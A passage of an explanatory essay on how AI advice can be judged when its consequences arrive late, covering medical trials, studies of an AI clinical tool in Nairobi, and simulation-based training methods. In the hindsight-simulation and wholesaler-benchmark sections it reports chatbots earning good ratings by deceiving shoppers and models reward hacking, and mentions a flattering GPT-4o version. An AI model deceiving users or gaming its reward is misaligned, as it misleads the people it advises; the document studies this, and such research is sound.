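A randomised trial assigns patients at random to treatment under the rule or to ordinary care. If the 2,000 hypothetical patients had been assigned their doses this way, each group of 1,000 would contain about 500 severely ill patients. About 300 patients would die on the low dose and 240 on the high dose, so the benefit would be visible even if nobody had measured severity. Random assignment balances both the factors doctors record and those they notice but don't write down. Pierre Louis's counts of bled patients lacked this protection because doctors had chosen when to bleed them.

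A trial also solves the problem of complete matches, because everyone in one group can be treated under the policy from start to finish unless their doctors override it. A trial would need about 1,500 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the death rate from 41% to 36%.

An old custom has an advantage over a policy learned from records because people have lived by it. But nobody assigned some Tukanoan families to wait two days for their bread and others to eat it at once. Families who keep a custom may differ from those who drop it in wealth, diet or care for their children, and any of these differences could explain why they thrive. Records provide careful counts of who died, which a custom lacks, but nobody has lived by the policy learned from them. In a trial, one group follows the rule, a comparable group does not, and researchers count the deaths in both.

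The trial's result still applies only to the rule and the kinds of patients studied. It is also an average, so a rule that saves lives overall may harm some patients. A trial with 90 days of follow-up cannot detect harms that take years to appear.

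## Personal and medical advice with consequences years later

A parent who asks a chatbot when to first give a baby peanut may not find out whether the advice was good until the child starts school. The developers of the sepsis programs had hospital records of who lived and who died, but there is usually no record of how advice like this turned out.

In 2000 the American Academy of Pediatrics advised parents of high-risk babies to keep peanut from them until age three. It dropped this advice in 2008 for lack of evidence, and in 2015 a London trial called LEAP showed that avoiding peanut did harm. The researchers randomly assigned 640 babies with severe eczema or egg allergy to eat peanut regularly or to avoid it. At age five, about 17% of the children who had avoided peanut were allergic to it, compared with about 3% of those who had eaten it.

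Advice to wait before giving a baby peanut is worse than advice to offer it early, but it looks better at first. A baby who never eats peanut never reacts to it, so parents who wait see no sign of trouble for years, while a few of those who offer it early see a rash the same afternoon. If parents rated the advice after a month, they might well prefer being told to wait.

### Where the information is lost

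A developer who wanted to learn from these parents would not know whether they followed the advice, because the conversation ends with the answer and nobody records it. A grandmother or a doctor may have told them something different, and the child's health over the next five years also depends on many other things.

Parents who ignore the advice make its effect harder to see. With allergy rates of 17% and 3%, about 70 babies in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. But suppose only 30% of parents follow the chatbot's advice, and the others' babies have a 10% risk whichever answer their parents received. The rates are then about 12% and 8%, and the developer needs about 800 babies in each group.

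Following up every family would still not be enough to show how the advice affected allergies. Parents who mention eczema may get a more cautious answer, and their babies are more likely to become allergic anyway. To avoid this confounding, the developer would have to randomly assign answers to parents.

By the time the results come in, the model is out of date. GPT-4o was released in May 2024, and the results of a trial of a medical tool built on it, discussed below, appeared in June 2026, even though the trial followed patients for only two weeks. A five-year study would take far longer. The lesson about peanut would still be useful for later models, but nobody would know whether those models gave the same advice as the one studied.

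The rewards that OpenAI and DeepSeek have described, such as users' ratings and automatic checks, arrive much sooner than the consequences of personal or medical advice, which can take years to appear. Neither company has described recording what later happened to people who took the advice, although OpenAI promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

### Physicians' rubrics in place of health

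Developers can ask physicians what a good answer would contain. OpenAI's HealthBench, released in 2025, is a set of health conversations, each with a rubric written by physicians. Each rubric item is worth positive or negative points, and a language model checks which items an answer meets. The score is the answer's total points divided by the maximum possible.

As an invented example, a rubric for the peanut question could give 7 points for asking about eczema and egg allergy and 5 for warning that whole nuts can choke a baby. An answer that does both scores 12/12. The rubric also takes away 8 points for advising parents to wait until the age of three, so adding this advice lowers the score to 4/12. In 2005 the physicians would probably have given 8 points for the advice to wait, so the answer that included it would have scored 20/20 and the better answer, which left it out, 12/20.

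Developers can also use rubrics like these as rewards, but HealthBench is a test, and many other tests use experts in a similar way. Mwaniki, Musau and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes*, had physicians rate answers to 507 written cases from Kenya on qualities such as accuracy and safety. In *When AI Gives Advice*, experts ranked AI models' personal advice above the most popular advice on Reddit, and preferred GPT-4o to the newer GPT-5 on every measure except sycophancy. According to TechTarget's *First study of ChatGPT Health questions triage efficacy*, ChatGPT Health, a medical version of ChatGPT, recommended care that was not urgent enough in 48% of the emergencies in one test. All these tests evaluate the advice itself, without patients whose health could improve or worsen.

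### Two studies in Nairobi clinics

Penda Health runs low-cost clinics in and around Nairobi, where patients usually see a clinical officer, who has less training than a doctor. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) studied AI Consult, a tool that uses GPT-4o to check the officer's notes during the visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal. The officer must read a red warning before continuing but may disregard it.

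Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of its clinical officers, and the study covers 39,849 visits between January and April 2025. OpenAI paid for the study, and some OpenAI staff co-wrote it. A panel of 108 physicians read the notes from 5,666 visits without knowing which officers had the tool. After a one-month introduction, officers with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it.

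Penda also phoned patients eight days after their visit. Among those who answered, 3.8% of patients seen with the tool were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. This difference could easily be due to chance, and about 60% of patients did not answer.

The physicians could judge only the notes, which the tool also affected. By the end of the study, officers with the tool typically wrote about 600 characters per visit, compared with about 490 for those without it. A fuller note can make the same care look better, so some of the drop in errors may reflect more complete notes. When two of OpenAI's models graded the notes, their grades showed 22% and 19% fewer treatment errors with the tool, a larger reduction than the physicians found. Korom and colleagues acknowledge that the reduction may be larger because a language model had already checked the notes as the officers wrote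 them.

Patients' behaviour was also an unreliable guide to quality. Of the patients given medicines that the physicians judged inappropriate, 7.9% sought care elsewhere, compared with 12.3% of those given only appropriate medicines. The researchers suggest that patients were satisfied when they got the medicine they thought they needed, whether or not they needed it. A developer who rewarded the tool when patients did not seek care elsewhere might therefore have encouraged inappropriate prescriptions.

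Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) later ran a stricter trial, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without an almost identical tool and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Experts judged each case for the main outcome, which was treatment failure within 14 days, such as death or symptoms that had not cleared up.

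Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients seen with the tool (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 seen without it (2.0%). After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. WEMU's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes this as a 23% decrease in treatment failures, although the raw count was slightly higher with the tool. The adjustment probably reversed the direction because the mix of clinics differed between the two groups. One clinic, for example, had 1,088 patients in the group with the tool and only 401 in the other.

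An expert panel reviewed 2,000 of the visits and again preferred the care given with the tool. The odds of an appropriate treatment plan were 71% higher with it. Patients were equally satisfied in both groups.

The trial was too small to show whether the better-rated care made patients healthier. Co-author Bilal Mateen told WEMU that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people. A simple calculation gives a similar figure: an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 2.0% to 1.8% requires about 73,000 patients in each group. The trial's results do make a large benefit within two weeks unlikely.

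Two weeks is also too short for some benefits to appear. Treating high blood pressure, for example, mainly prevents strokes and heart attacks years later. Agweyu and colleagues did count new diagnoses of high blood pressure and found no clear difference.

### What people do with personal advice

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, that recruited 2,302 people in the UK. Most of them talked with GPT-4o for 20 minutes about a problem with their health, career or relationships. A randomly chosen control group talked with it about their hobbies. About 95% returned two to three weeks later.

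By then, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the model's advice. Even among people with the most severe problems, 62% said so. The chatbot had also offered suggestions to the control group, and 59.5% of that group said they had followed them.

The team combined several questionnaires on mood, anxiety, depression and life satisfaction into one score. Immediately after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem scored 0.09 lower than the control group. At the follow-up, the gap was 0.02, too small to distinguish from zero. People who followed the advice did better than those who ignored it, but this was equally true of advice about hobbies. Perhaps acting on any suggestion helps, or people who were ready to make changes would have felt better anyway.

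The trial doesn't show that asking a chatbot about a problem does no good, because everyone in it talked to a chatbot. There was no group that asked a friend or kept the problem to themselves. Luettgau and colleagues also didn't compare good advice with bad. They filtered out potentially harmful messages, so the trial provides little evidence about the worst answers a model might give. People can take up running within three weeks, but they can't find out in that time whether leaving a career was wise.

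*Living with AI Companions* (2026) describes a much longer follow-up. The researchers surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service offering chatbots with personalities, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. Sustained companionship with chatbots predicted lower well-being, apparently because these users had less contact with other people. The study was observational, so unhappiness may have led people to the chatbots. Most of the original users did not take the second survey, and the statistical correction for this depends on assumptions about who dropped out.

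A year is still too short to judge career advice. After ten years, a nurse who retrained as a programmer can say how things turned out, but not what would have happened if she had stayed in nursing. A recession, a divorce or a good manager may have affected the outcome more than her decision did.

### When an early measure can stand for a late one

Medical researchers face the same delay and often use a surrogate outcome, an early measure that stands in for a late one. They may, for instance, measure blood pressure because waiting for strokes would take years. The effect of a treatment on the late outcome has two parts:

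$$\text{late effect} = b \times \text{early effect} + d$$

Here *b* is how much a change in the early measure changes the late outcome, and *d* is the treatment's effect on the late outcome by other routes. The surrogate is reliable if earlier trials have established *b* and *d* is small. In 1989, the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a strict version of this condition, in which knowing the treatment doesn't help us predict the late outcome once we know the early measure. Blood pressure comes fairly close for many drugs, because large trials have measured both blood pressure and strokes.

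Suppressing irregular heartbeats turned out to be a bad surrogate for survival. After a heart attack, patients with many extra heartbeats are more likely to die, so in the 1980s doctors prescribed drugs to suppress the extra beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested whether this saved lives, enrolling only patients whose extra beats the drugs had already reduced. Within about ten months, 63 of 755 patients taking two of these drugs had died, compared with 26 of 743 taking a placebo. The drugs had reduced extra heartbeats but more than doubled the death rate.

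Extra heartbeats predicted death, so the surrogate looked convincing. But that was a correlation across patients, and it could not show what would happen when a drug changed the heartbeats. The same caution applies to the correlation *r* between approval and outcomes. Even if people who enjoy their conversations with a chatbot also tend to do well in life, a more enjoyable answer may not make anyone's life better. To choose between answers, a developer needs to know whether the answers people enjoy more also serve them better.

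Mood right after a conversation can be a misleading surrogate for well-being. *Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence* (2025) reports that talking to a chatbot improved people's mood more than writing a journal did, particularly on negative subjects, but leaves open whether the benefit lasts. In the UK trial, the difference in well-being right after the conversation had disappeared within three weeks. Rewarding the model for immediate mood would have taught it to steer people away from their problems and towards their hobbies, with no lasting benefit.

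Developers could look for a better surrogate by running many trials that compare different kinds of answer and measure both the early reaction and the later result. Even a good surrogate could stop predicting the later result once developers trained a model on it, because of reward hacking.

### What models inherit from medical trials

The LEAP trial followed children until age five to test whether eating peanut from infancy prevents peanut allergy. Pretraining text contains reports of the trial and the guidelines that followed, so a model can learn the result from text, as most doctors did. A model can therefore give advice that researchers have tested on people's health, even though nobody has followed up the model's own users.

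Some of this knowledge covers questions that seem almost untestable. The economist Steven Levitt invited people who could not decide about a change in their lives to toss a coin on a website. For important decisions such as quitting a job, people whose toss came up in favor of the change were more likely to make it, and were happier six months later. The participants were volunteers who reported their own happiness, and six months is a small part of a career, but this is still better evidence than most friends could offer.

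Pretraining gives a model more tested knowledge than any one adviser could gather, which is the best reason to trust it on medical questions. But people also write, publish and copy claims for reasons other than test results, so a claim can become common in the training text because it is interesting or reassuring.

Suppose 40 trials test a useless remedy and two find a benefit by luck. Journals publish both, but only 10 of the other 38. Websites then repeat each favourable result 50 times and each unfavourable one 5 times. The internet now contains 100 passages for the remedy and 50 against it, although 95% of the trials found no benefit. These figures are invented, but each step is familiar.

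Pretraining teaches a model to imitate text, so the model tends to repeat common claims. If 60% of the passages answering questions like a parent's recommend waiting to give a child peanut, a model that matches the text well will recommend waiting about 60% of the time. It can do better if the question or its instructions point towards current medical sources, and later training can favour up-to-date guidelines. Models will therefore probably give the right advice on famous reversals such as the one on peanut. They are more likely to repeat wrong advice that nobody has tested.

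Personal experience reaches the text even more selectively. People who left a career and did well often write about it within a year or two. Those who regret leaving may prefer not to write about it, and those who stayed and were content have little to report.

Tested knowledge may also be wrong for a particular user. Agweyu and colleagues warn that most training text comes from rich countries and may not suit the diseases and resources of poorer ones. Penda put local guidelines into the tool's instructions, but some clinical officers still complained that its advice did not match Kenyan practice. Trial results also apply only to certain patients. LEAP excluded babies who already had a strong reaction to peanut in a skin test, because eating it might have been dangerous for them. A chatbot that tells such a baby's parents to offer peanut is repeating well-tested advice that does not apply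 to their child.

### Complaints, lawsuits and withdrawn models

Developers do hear about some harms through user complaints, journalists' investigations and families' lawsuits. Luettgau and colleagues mention high-profile cases in which conversations with chatbots allegedly contributed to psychotic episodes and suicides. A developer can then change the training or withdraw the model, as OpenAI did with the flattering version of GPT-4o. This feedback from real consequences can affect which models stay in use.

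However, it mostly picks up harms that are sudden and easy to connect with a conversation. According to an OpenAI figure reported by TechTarget, about a quarter of ChatGPT's 800 million regular users, or 200 million people, ask a health question each week. If one in a thousand of them follows dietary advice that raises the risk of a heart attack over ten years from 10% to 11%, those 200,000 people will have 22,000 heart attacks, 2,000 of them due to the advice.

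None of these patients could tell whether the advice was to blame. If *RR* is the ratio of the two risks, the chance that it caused a given patient's heart attack is roughly

$$\frac{RR - 1}{RR} = \frac{1.1 - 1}{1.1} \approx 9\%$$

A civil court usually asks whether the defendant more likely than not caused the harm. On this evidence alone, the advice would need to have at least doubled the risk to meet that test, so advice that raised the risk by less could cause 2,000 heart attacks without giving any of the victims a case.

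Incident reports show more clearly how something went wrong. During the first Penda study, staff filed 12 patient safety reports, seven of them about patients seen with the tool. These numbers are too small to compare the two groups. In one case, a young adult with chest pain died after seeing an officer who did not have the tool. GPT-4o had been checking that officer's notes for the study, without showing the officer its feedback, and had recommended a closer examination of the heart and lungs. In the group with the tool, an infant with low oxygen died although the tool had recommended oxygen. The officer may never have seen the warning, because the tool did not display warnings reliably at that stage. The fault to correct was in the display, and rewarding the model for better medical advice would not have fixed it.

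Withdrawing a model is also a crude response. When OpenAI restored the earlier version of GPT-4o, it removed the flattery along with any improvements the update had made. And if a company withdraws a model because a newer one is cheaper or more popular, the withdrawal doesn't show whether the old model's advice was good.

### When the adviser does not see the result

Some researchers worry about how a culture will change as more of its advice comes from AI. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that customs have always depended on people to pass them on. A custom that badly damaged its followers tended to disappear when their community failed, which limited the harm it could do. If AI systems can create and spread ideas themselves, an idea may survive even though it is bad for people.

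People develop and revise their beliefs by talking to one another. *Memetic Capture* (Sahoo, 2026) claims that when AI systems replace people as conversation partners, this cuts the link between cultural change and human experience. The paper offers an argument for this claim but no measurements.

Fijian mothers learn food taboos from women who have raised children and who live close enough to see how the next baby does. A grandmother who gives bad advice about feeding may see the child fall ill. She can be wrong about the cause, but she has a chance to change her mind before her next grandchild is born. A chatbot gives its answer to millions of parents, and few of them normally report back.

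Advice can also become more common without anybody trying it, because AI-written text becomes training material for later models. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users and journalists published its conversations, and other companies' models could later imitate it after a few lines of prompting. Medical advice could spread the same way, and each copy would look like further support for it.

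Some of the link between advice and its results remains, because parents who take a chatbot's advice still see how the child does and talk to other parents. Seeing the results did not reliably correct bad advice in the past either. Europeans bled the sick for two thousand years with doctors and families at the bedside. A company with hundreds of millions of users could, with their consent, learn more about the results of its advice than any village could. The UK trial reached 95% of its participants again after a few weeks, so for short delays the main obstacle is that developers would have to ask users what happened.

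## Experiments that simulate later consequences

When the real consequences of advice take too long to appear, a developer can simulate them and train on the simulation. Two research teams have tried this with language models. One showed raters a simulated result before asking them to rate the advice. The other had models run a simulated business in which a shortage today can lead to lost orders weeks later.

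### Why early ratings reward raised hopes

Someone who rates advice before following it is rating how well they expect it to work. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) point out that the advice itself influences this expectation. A chatbot can therefore earn a better rating by giving better advice or by making people more hopeful about its advice.

Suppose a shopper needs a television with 8K resolution. The cheapest set's description doesn't give the resolution, and 20% of such sets have 8K. Buying it is worth 1 to the shopper if it has 8K and −1 if it doesn't, and buying nothing is worth 0. An honest chatbot says the resolution is unknown, so the shopper buys nothing. A dishonest one claims the set has 8K, so the shopper becomes 90% sure that it does and buys it.

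| Chatbot | What the shopper expects when rating | Average result |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0 | 0 |
| Dishonest | 0.8 | −0.6 |

Training on the early rating rewards the lie, while training on the result rewards honesty.

Liang and colleagues call their remedy hindsight simulation. After the conversation, a simulated shopper decides what to buy. A world model, which predicts what follows from an action, then supplies the result. The rater gives a rating only after that. The world model isn't given what the chatbot said, so the chatbot can't improve the simulated result by exaggerating.

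Liang and colleagues argue that this works even if the world model is inaccurate. Their claim holds for the incentive to exaggerate, but an inaccurate simulator can still reward bad advice. If the simulator gave 8K to 40% of unlabelled sets, the lie would average −0.2 and still score below honesty. At 60%, it would average 0.2 and training would favour it.

The simulation also has to stop somewhere. Liang and colleagues add up the value of each later step to the user, discounting each step by a factor γ, and show that stopping after *N* steps changes the comparison between two ways of advising by at most

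$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}(\bar r - \underline r)}{1-\gamma}$$

where $\bar r$ and $\underline r$ are the highest and lowest possible values of a single step. As a share of everything that could be at stake, this is $\gamma^{N+1}$. With yearly steps and γ = 0.97, a ten-year simulation could miss up to 72% of what matters to the user, and getting below 5% would take about 98 years. The formula covers only what happens after the simulation stops, not the simulator's mistakes before then.

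### Two hundred shoppers

Liang and colleagues tested the method mainly on shopping. Each shopper had one firm requirement and a choice of three products. The chatbot could see a table of the products' features, but the shopper had to ask the chatbot about them. They trained two small models, Llama-2-7B from 2023 and Llama-3-8B from 2024, and used a larger one, Llama-3.1-70B, as the shopper, the rater and the world model.

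They measured what they call true utility, which is 0 if the shopper buys nothing, −1 if the product fails the requirement, and otherwise the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid.

Training Llama-2-7B on early ratings raised its average rating to 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1 but lowered its true utility to −0.71. With hindsight training, the rating was 0.41 and true utility was 0.18. Utility was still 0.12 when the small model served as its own world model, so using a weaker simulator reduced utility only a little here.

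The team then recruited 200 people online and gave each person one shopping task, with prepared answers from one of two versions of Llama-3-8B. Participants rated the chatbot after deciding whether to buy. Those who had bought something then learned whether it met the requirement, and chose whether to keep or return it. Everyone then rated the chatbot again.

| Measure | Ordinary feedback training | Hindsight training |
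|---|---|---|
| Rating before the result (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the result (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret | 64% | 23% |

The two chatbots received nearly the same early ratings, although the one trained without hindsight left people worse off on average than if they had bought nothing. Early ratings had a significant positive correlation with true utility among people who used the hindsight-trained chatbot, but no significant correlation among those who used the other.

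This is good evidence that bad advice can get good early ratings, but the experiment was an easy test of simulation because the consequence was a single fact already in the product table. Participants took about five minutes, and nobody bought a television. There were only ten shopping tasks, and people given the same task and chatbot chose from the same prepared answers, so the results are weaker evidence about new tasks than 200 separate conversations would be. However, the hindsight-trained model did better fairly consistently across the ten tasks.

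The ratings used in training also came from Llama-3.1-70B, not from people. In a separate check, its preference matched that of most human participants on all ten tasks, but ten tasks are too few to rule out a true agreement rate as low as 75%. No independent team appears to have repeated the study, and larger, newer models might behave differently.

In one failure, a shopper wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models had them, at $950 and $770. The hindsight-trained chatbot mentioned only the $950 one, and the shopper bought it. From the purchase alone, the shopper had no reason to complain, because the racks were adjustable, but true utility was 770/950, or 0.81. Liang and colleagues also tried a version that shows the rater everything, including the products the shopper did not buy, which is possible in a simulated shop because its makers know every product in it.

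### A wholesaler whose customers order less

*Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes, 2026) studies longer delays. Its benchmark, SMB Bench, simulates 90 days at a fresh produce wholesaler. A language model does the buying, and its score is the change in the value of the business.

The difficulty is credit assignment, or working out which earlier decisions produced a later result. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra averaged about 26 calls a day in this simulation, so a single profit figure was the only grade for about 2,300 calls.

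Each morning the model starts a fresh conversation with access to the business records and its own notes. It orders stock for walk-in shoppers and for six restaurants and caterers. If it chooses to protect these six customers against shortages, the simulator buys any missing goods at a local market for about 2.5 times the wholesale price.

Protection costs money immediately, but the harm from going without it comes later. In 12 of the 18 tasks, customers who receive incomplete deliveries gradually order less. If 10% of a customer's goods are missing for three weeks, their orders fall by two-thirds, or about 5% a day. On the first day, nothing in the records distinguishes these tasks from the six in which customers don't react.

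The model's own decisions also distort its evidence. A shop can't record sales of something it has run out of, so a shortage looks like low demand. If a product sells 9 kilograms on a day when its shelf is empty for 8 of the 16 opening hours, shoppers would probably have bought about 18 if it had stayed in stock. A buyer who treats the sales figure as demand will order too little, run out again and record another low figure.

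### What the models noticed and what they did

Bansal and colleagues compared 16 leading models with a fixed buying rule. The rule orders enough to meet expected demand until the next delivery, plus a buffer of a day and a half. It uses no notes and never adapts. The rule made $6,412 a quarter on average, and only three of the models did better. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, made $7,749, and the worst lost $8,667. A program written to follow experienced wholesalers' practices made $10,795.

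The team examined nine of the models more closely across 323 quarters in which customers reacted to shortages. In 21.4% of those quarters, the model wrote that orders were falling because of its own incomplete deliveries. In 3.7%, it wrote this and also extended protection to all six customers within three days.

Some models had less to notice because they protected customers early. In the tasks that tested only customer loss, Google's Gemini 4 Argon had full protection in place by day 14, and GPT-6 Astra had 93.5%. Even if we leave out both models and credit every prompt response to the other seven, the figure is under 5%.

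The models often had the right explanation but didn't act on it. In 26 quarters, xAI's Grok 4.7 connected falling orders to its shortages, but it never responded within three days. GPT-6 Astra noted that broccoli had sold out seven days in a row, then ran out on nine of the next ten days. For two of the models, the team replayed weeks with severe shortages and placed orders based on the models' notes. This raised the value of the business by 1.3% to 2.7% of sales.

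Other models drew the wrong conclusion from too little evidence. After eight days, Grok 4.7 wrote that there was no evidence that shortages reduced later orders, and left protection off. It wrote this both in a quarter where customers reacted to shortages and in the matching quarter where they didn't. In the quarter where they reacted, unprotected customers' orders fell to between 11% and 20% of normal. Henrich's imagined mother made the same mistake when her family stayed well for a while on her shortened recipe.

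One run by Gemini 4 Argon went much better because the model could compare customers it had protected with customers it hadn't. It protected two of its six customers on day 2. By day 10, those two were ordering as much as ever, while the other four had cut their orders by nearly half. The model protected those four that morning.

### Training from saved mornings

Bansal and colleagues then tried to teach the skill to open models from the Qwen family. They first rewarded individual decisions about ordering onions. The reward went up, but profit over 90 days went down, because onions share trucks, storage and cash with everything else the wholesaler buys. This is reward hacking on a small scale, and the team stopped it by grading the full 90 days instead.

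The researchers also trained a model to imitate 65,235 actions from the most profitable runs of leading models. In tests starting on day 60 of a quarter, 17 of 24 attempts ended early because of errors such as malformed commands, and none beat the original run. A plausible explanation is that the training records contained the leading models' actions but not the private reasoning behind them.

The method that worked better starts from saved mornings. The team takes a recorded quarter by a leading model, picks a morning between day 60 and day 85, and restores the business exactly as it stood. The model being trained, Qwen3.8-27B, then plays out the rest of the quarter four times. Each attempt earns a reward of 1 if the final profit beats the recorded one and 0 if it doesn't. Its advantage is

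$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \bar R}{\bar R}$$

where $R_i$ is its reward and $\bar R$ is the average of the four. One success in four gets an advantage of 3, and each failure gets −1. As with DeepSeek's method, the model learns nothing if all four succeed or all four fail.

In one example, the recorded quarter had lost $3,632. Two attempts from the saved morning lost $2,725 and $2,883, so each got an advantage of 1. A third attempt switched off customer protection and lost $3,725, and a fourth ran out of cash and lost $3,737, so each got an advantage of −1.

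Starting late in the quarter shortens the delay between a decision and its grade. It also removes the confounding that affected the sepsis programs, because the same business gets all four treatments, with the same past and the same future random events.

Simulated runs need far less data to show a decision's effect when they share the same past and random events. Suppose a decision adds $700 to a company's quarterly profit, which varies for unrelated reasons with a standard deviation of $5,000. Detecting the difference 80% of the time would take about 800 quarters with the decision and 800 without it. If sharing the past and the random events cut the standard deviation to $1,000, 32 of each would be enough. These figures are invented, but the advantage is real, and it isn't available outside simulation, where a patient or a career can't be returned to an earlier state to try a different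 decision.

The team got worse results when they rewarded dollars of profit directly. A crashed attempt counted as a loss of about $65,000, which made the other three attempts from that morning look excellent by comparison. Some of those got a large positive advantage even though they finished more than $3,000 behind the recorded quarter.

The final test was on a business that had not been used in training or in writing the instructions. The trained and untrained versions of the model each ran it for 12 quarters with identical instructions.

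| Measure | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Times protection was reversed, per quarter | 5.8 | 1.0 |
| Quarters losing more than $10,000 | 3 of 12 | 1 of 12 |
| Recognised the effect of empty shelves | 84.7% | 85.6% |
| Average profit | −$5,984 | −$4,495 |

Training made the model more consistent but hardly changed how often it recognised the problem. The gain in profit was $1,489 with a standard error of $1,133, so a 95% interval runs from a loss of about $730 to a gain of about $3,710. If the true gain is $1,489, each version would need to run for about 55 quarters to give an 80% chance of detecting it.

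About 60% of the total gain came from one pair of quarters, in which the untrained model lost $13,913 and the trained model lost $3,182. After an incomplete delivery and then one normal order for onions, the untrained model treated protection as not worth the money and switched it off in 31 separate steps.

The instructions for both versions included a rule to protect every customer from the first day, which the researchers had drawn from records of other businesses. Training mostly taught the model to stick to this rule, and neither version had discovered the value of protection on its own.

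Sticking to this behavior led the trained model to spend $11,868 a quarter on emergency purchases, compared with GPT-6 Astra's $4,190. About 90% of that spending came when affordable wholesale offers were open or had been open earlier, so the model was relying on protection when it should have ordered more stock.

### Silver and Sutton's case for real experience

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver and Richard Sutton, two leading reinforcement learning researchers, say they want AI systems to learn from what happens in the world. They describe ordinary ratings as "human prejudgement" because raters decide whether an action is good without seeing its consequences. They argue that this limits what a model can learn, since it can't discover a strategy that its raters fail to appreciate.

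"Welcome to the Era of Experience" proposes "grounded" rewards, which come from the model's environment. A health assistant's reward could depend on a user's resting heart rate, sleep and activity over months, and a language tutor's could depend on exam results. People can also supply grounded rewards, for example by eating a cake and reporting whether it tasted good. Such a report is similar to the second rating in the shopping experiment, but it follows a real result instead of a simulated one.

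A user's goals are usually vaguer than any single measurement. Silver and Sutton therefore suggest combining several measurements into a reward according to the user's goal, and adjusting the combination when the user is dissatisfied. They also want the system to use a world model to compare possible actions, and to keep correcting that model as real results come in.

Silver and Sutton acknowledge that the delay remains. They note that a new drug still needs trials, which take time, and suggest that this may limit how fast AI systems improve themselves.

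The essay is a proposal and reports no trial of such a health assistant or tutor. Its examples of grounded signals include profit, "likes" and health measurements. Any of these can be a poor proxy, as extra heartbeats were in the trial of heart drugs. Adjusting the reward based on users' satisfaction would not correct for harm that develops too slowly for them to notice.

Silver and Sutton are also wary of simulators. Programs trained in simulation learned to beat people at Go, chess and StarCraft but, according to the essay, did not progress to open-ended problems in the real world. Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed, who have since founded a company called Oak Lab, consider synthetic data "a big mistake", according to Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*. Kahn (2026) reports in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* that Silver's company,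 Ineffable Intelligence, plans to use the methods behind DeepMind's game-playing systems.

### Consequences that the makers left out

The main objection to simulated consequences is that a simulator contains only the causes its makers put there. For example, the Amazonian way of preparing cassava protected people from a slow poisoning that nobody understood, and a simulator built by those people would have left the poisoning out.

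While developing the instructions for SMB Bench, Bansal and colleagues added a rule to protect every customer from the first day, together with a limit on stock. Average profit rose by $10,616 in quarters where customers reacted to shortages and fell by $9,346 in quarters where they didn't. These averages come from few runs, and the team changed two rules at once. But if the team had not thought to simulate customers' reactions, training on profit would have taught the model to leave customers unprotected.

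If a simulator is built on a mistaken belief, more training in it would make a chatbot's advice worse. A simulator based on the standard paediatric advice of 2000 would have wrongly shown fewer allergies in children who avoided peanut until age three. A chatbot trained on it would have learned to tell parents to wait. A rater who saw the simulated child reach school age in good health might also have been more confident in that advice than one who saw no result.

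Bansal and colleagues considered seven conditions, one of them normal, for each of their six businesses. They kept a delayed harm only if something could be done about it and if ignoring it cost at least 0.25% of usual revenue in four or more of the businesses. Four harms were too small to keep, including a reaction by walk-in shoppers. A minimum size is sensible for a benchmark, which needs problems big enough to measure. But the size of each harm depended on rules the team had written, and real walk-in shoppers may react more strongly.

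A simulator can surprise its makers because the rules they write can combine in ways that nobody worked out beforehand. The trained model's trouble with emergency purchases, for example, came from the interaction of delivery times, price reductions and limited cash. The makers deliberately included each of these in the simulator, but it took a detailed audit of the runs to find out how they had combined. Such surprises can only come from causes that someone included.

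### Fitting and correcting a simulator

A simulator's makers can include the effects of a cause they don't understand, as long as they have records of those effects. If records showed that families who skipped a step in preparing their food were more often ill twenty years later, a simulator fitted to those records would also make such families ill more often, even if its makers didn't know why.

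In SMB Bench, Bansal and colleagues based demand from walk-in shoppers on a public retail dataset, prices on US government reports, and shelf lives on a university's storage guides. However, they list no data behind the rule for how restaurants and caterers react to shortages, so the delayed consequence, which is the most important part of the simulation, has the least evidence behind it.

Developers can also correct a simulator by comparing it with what really happened. *Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity* (2026) does this for simulated chatbot users. Several language models act out a conversation based on a written description of a real user. Another model compares the simulated user's behaviour with the real user's and describes the differences. The method then rewrites the description of the user to account for those differences, and repeats the process. This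 can make a simulated user talk more like the real one, but a record of a conversation doesn't show the user's health ten years later.

Even a simulator that closely matches the records it was fitted to can be wrong about the effects of new advice. A simulator fitted to the records of heart patients in the 1980s might have treated extra heartbeats as a cause of death and recommended the drugs that suppressed them, which turned out to kill people. Correcting such an error requires testing the new advice in a trial.

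If a harm takes ten years to appear, the first correction of this kind will take at least ten years. A developer can then put the result into a simulator and use it in millions of training attempts within days. For example, a simulated childhood can include the result of the five-year peanut trial without anyone repeating the trial.
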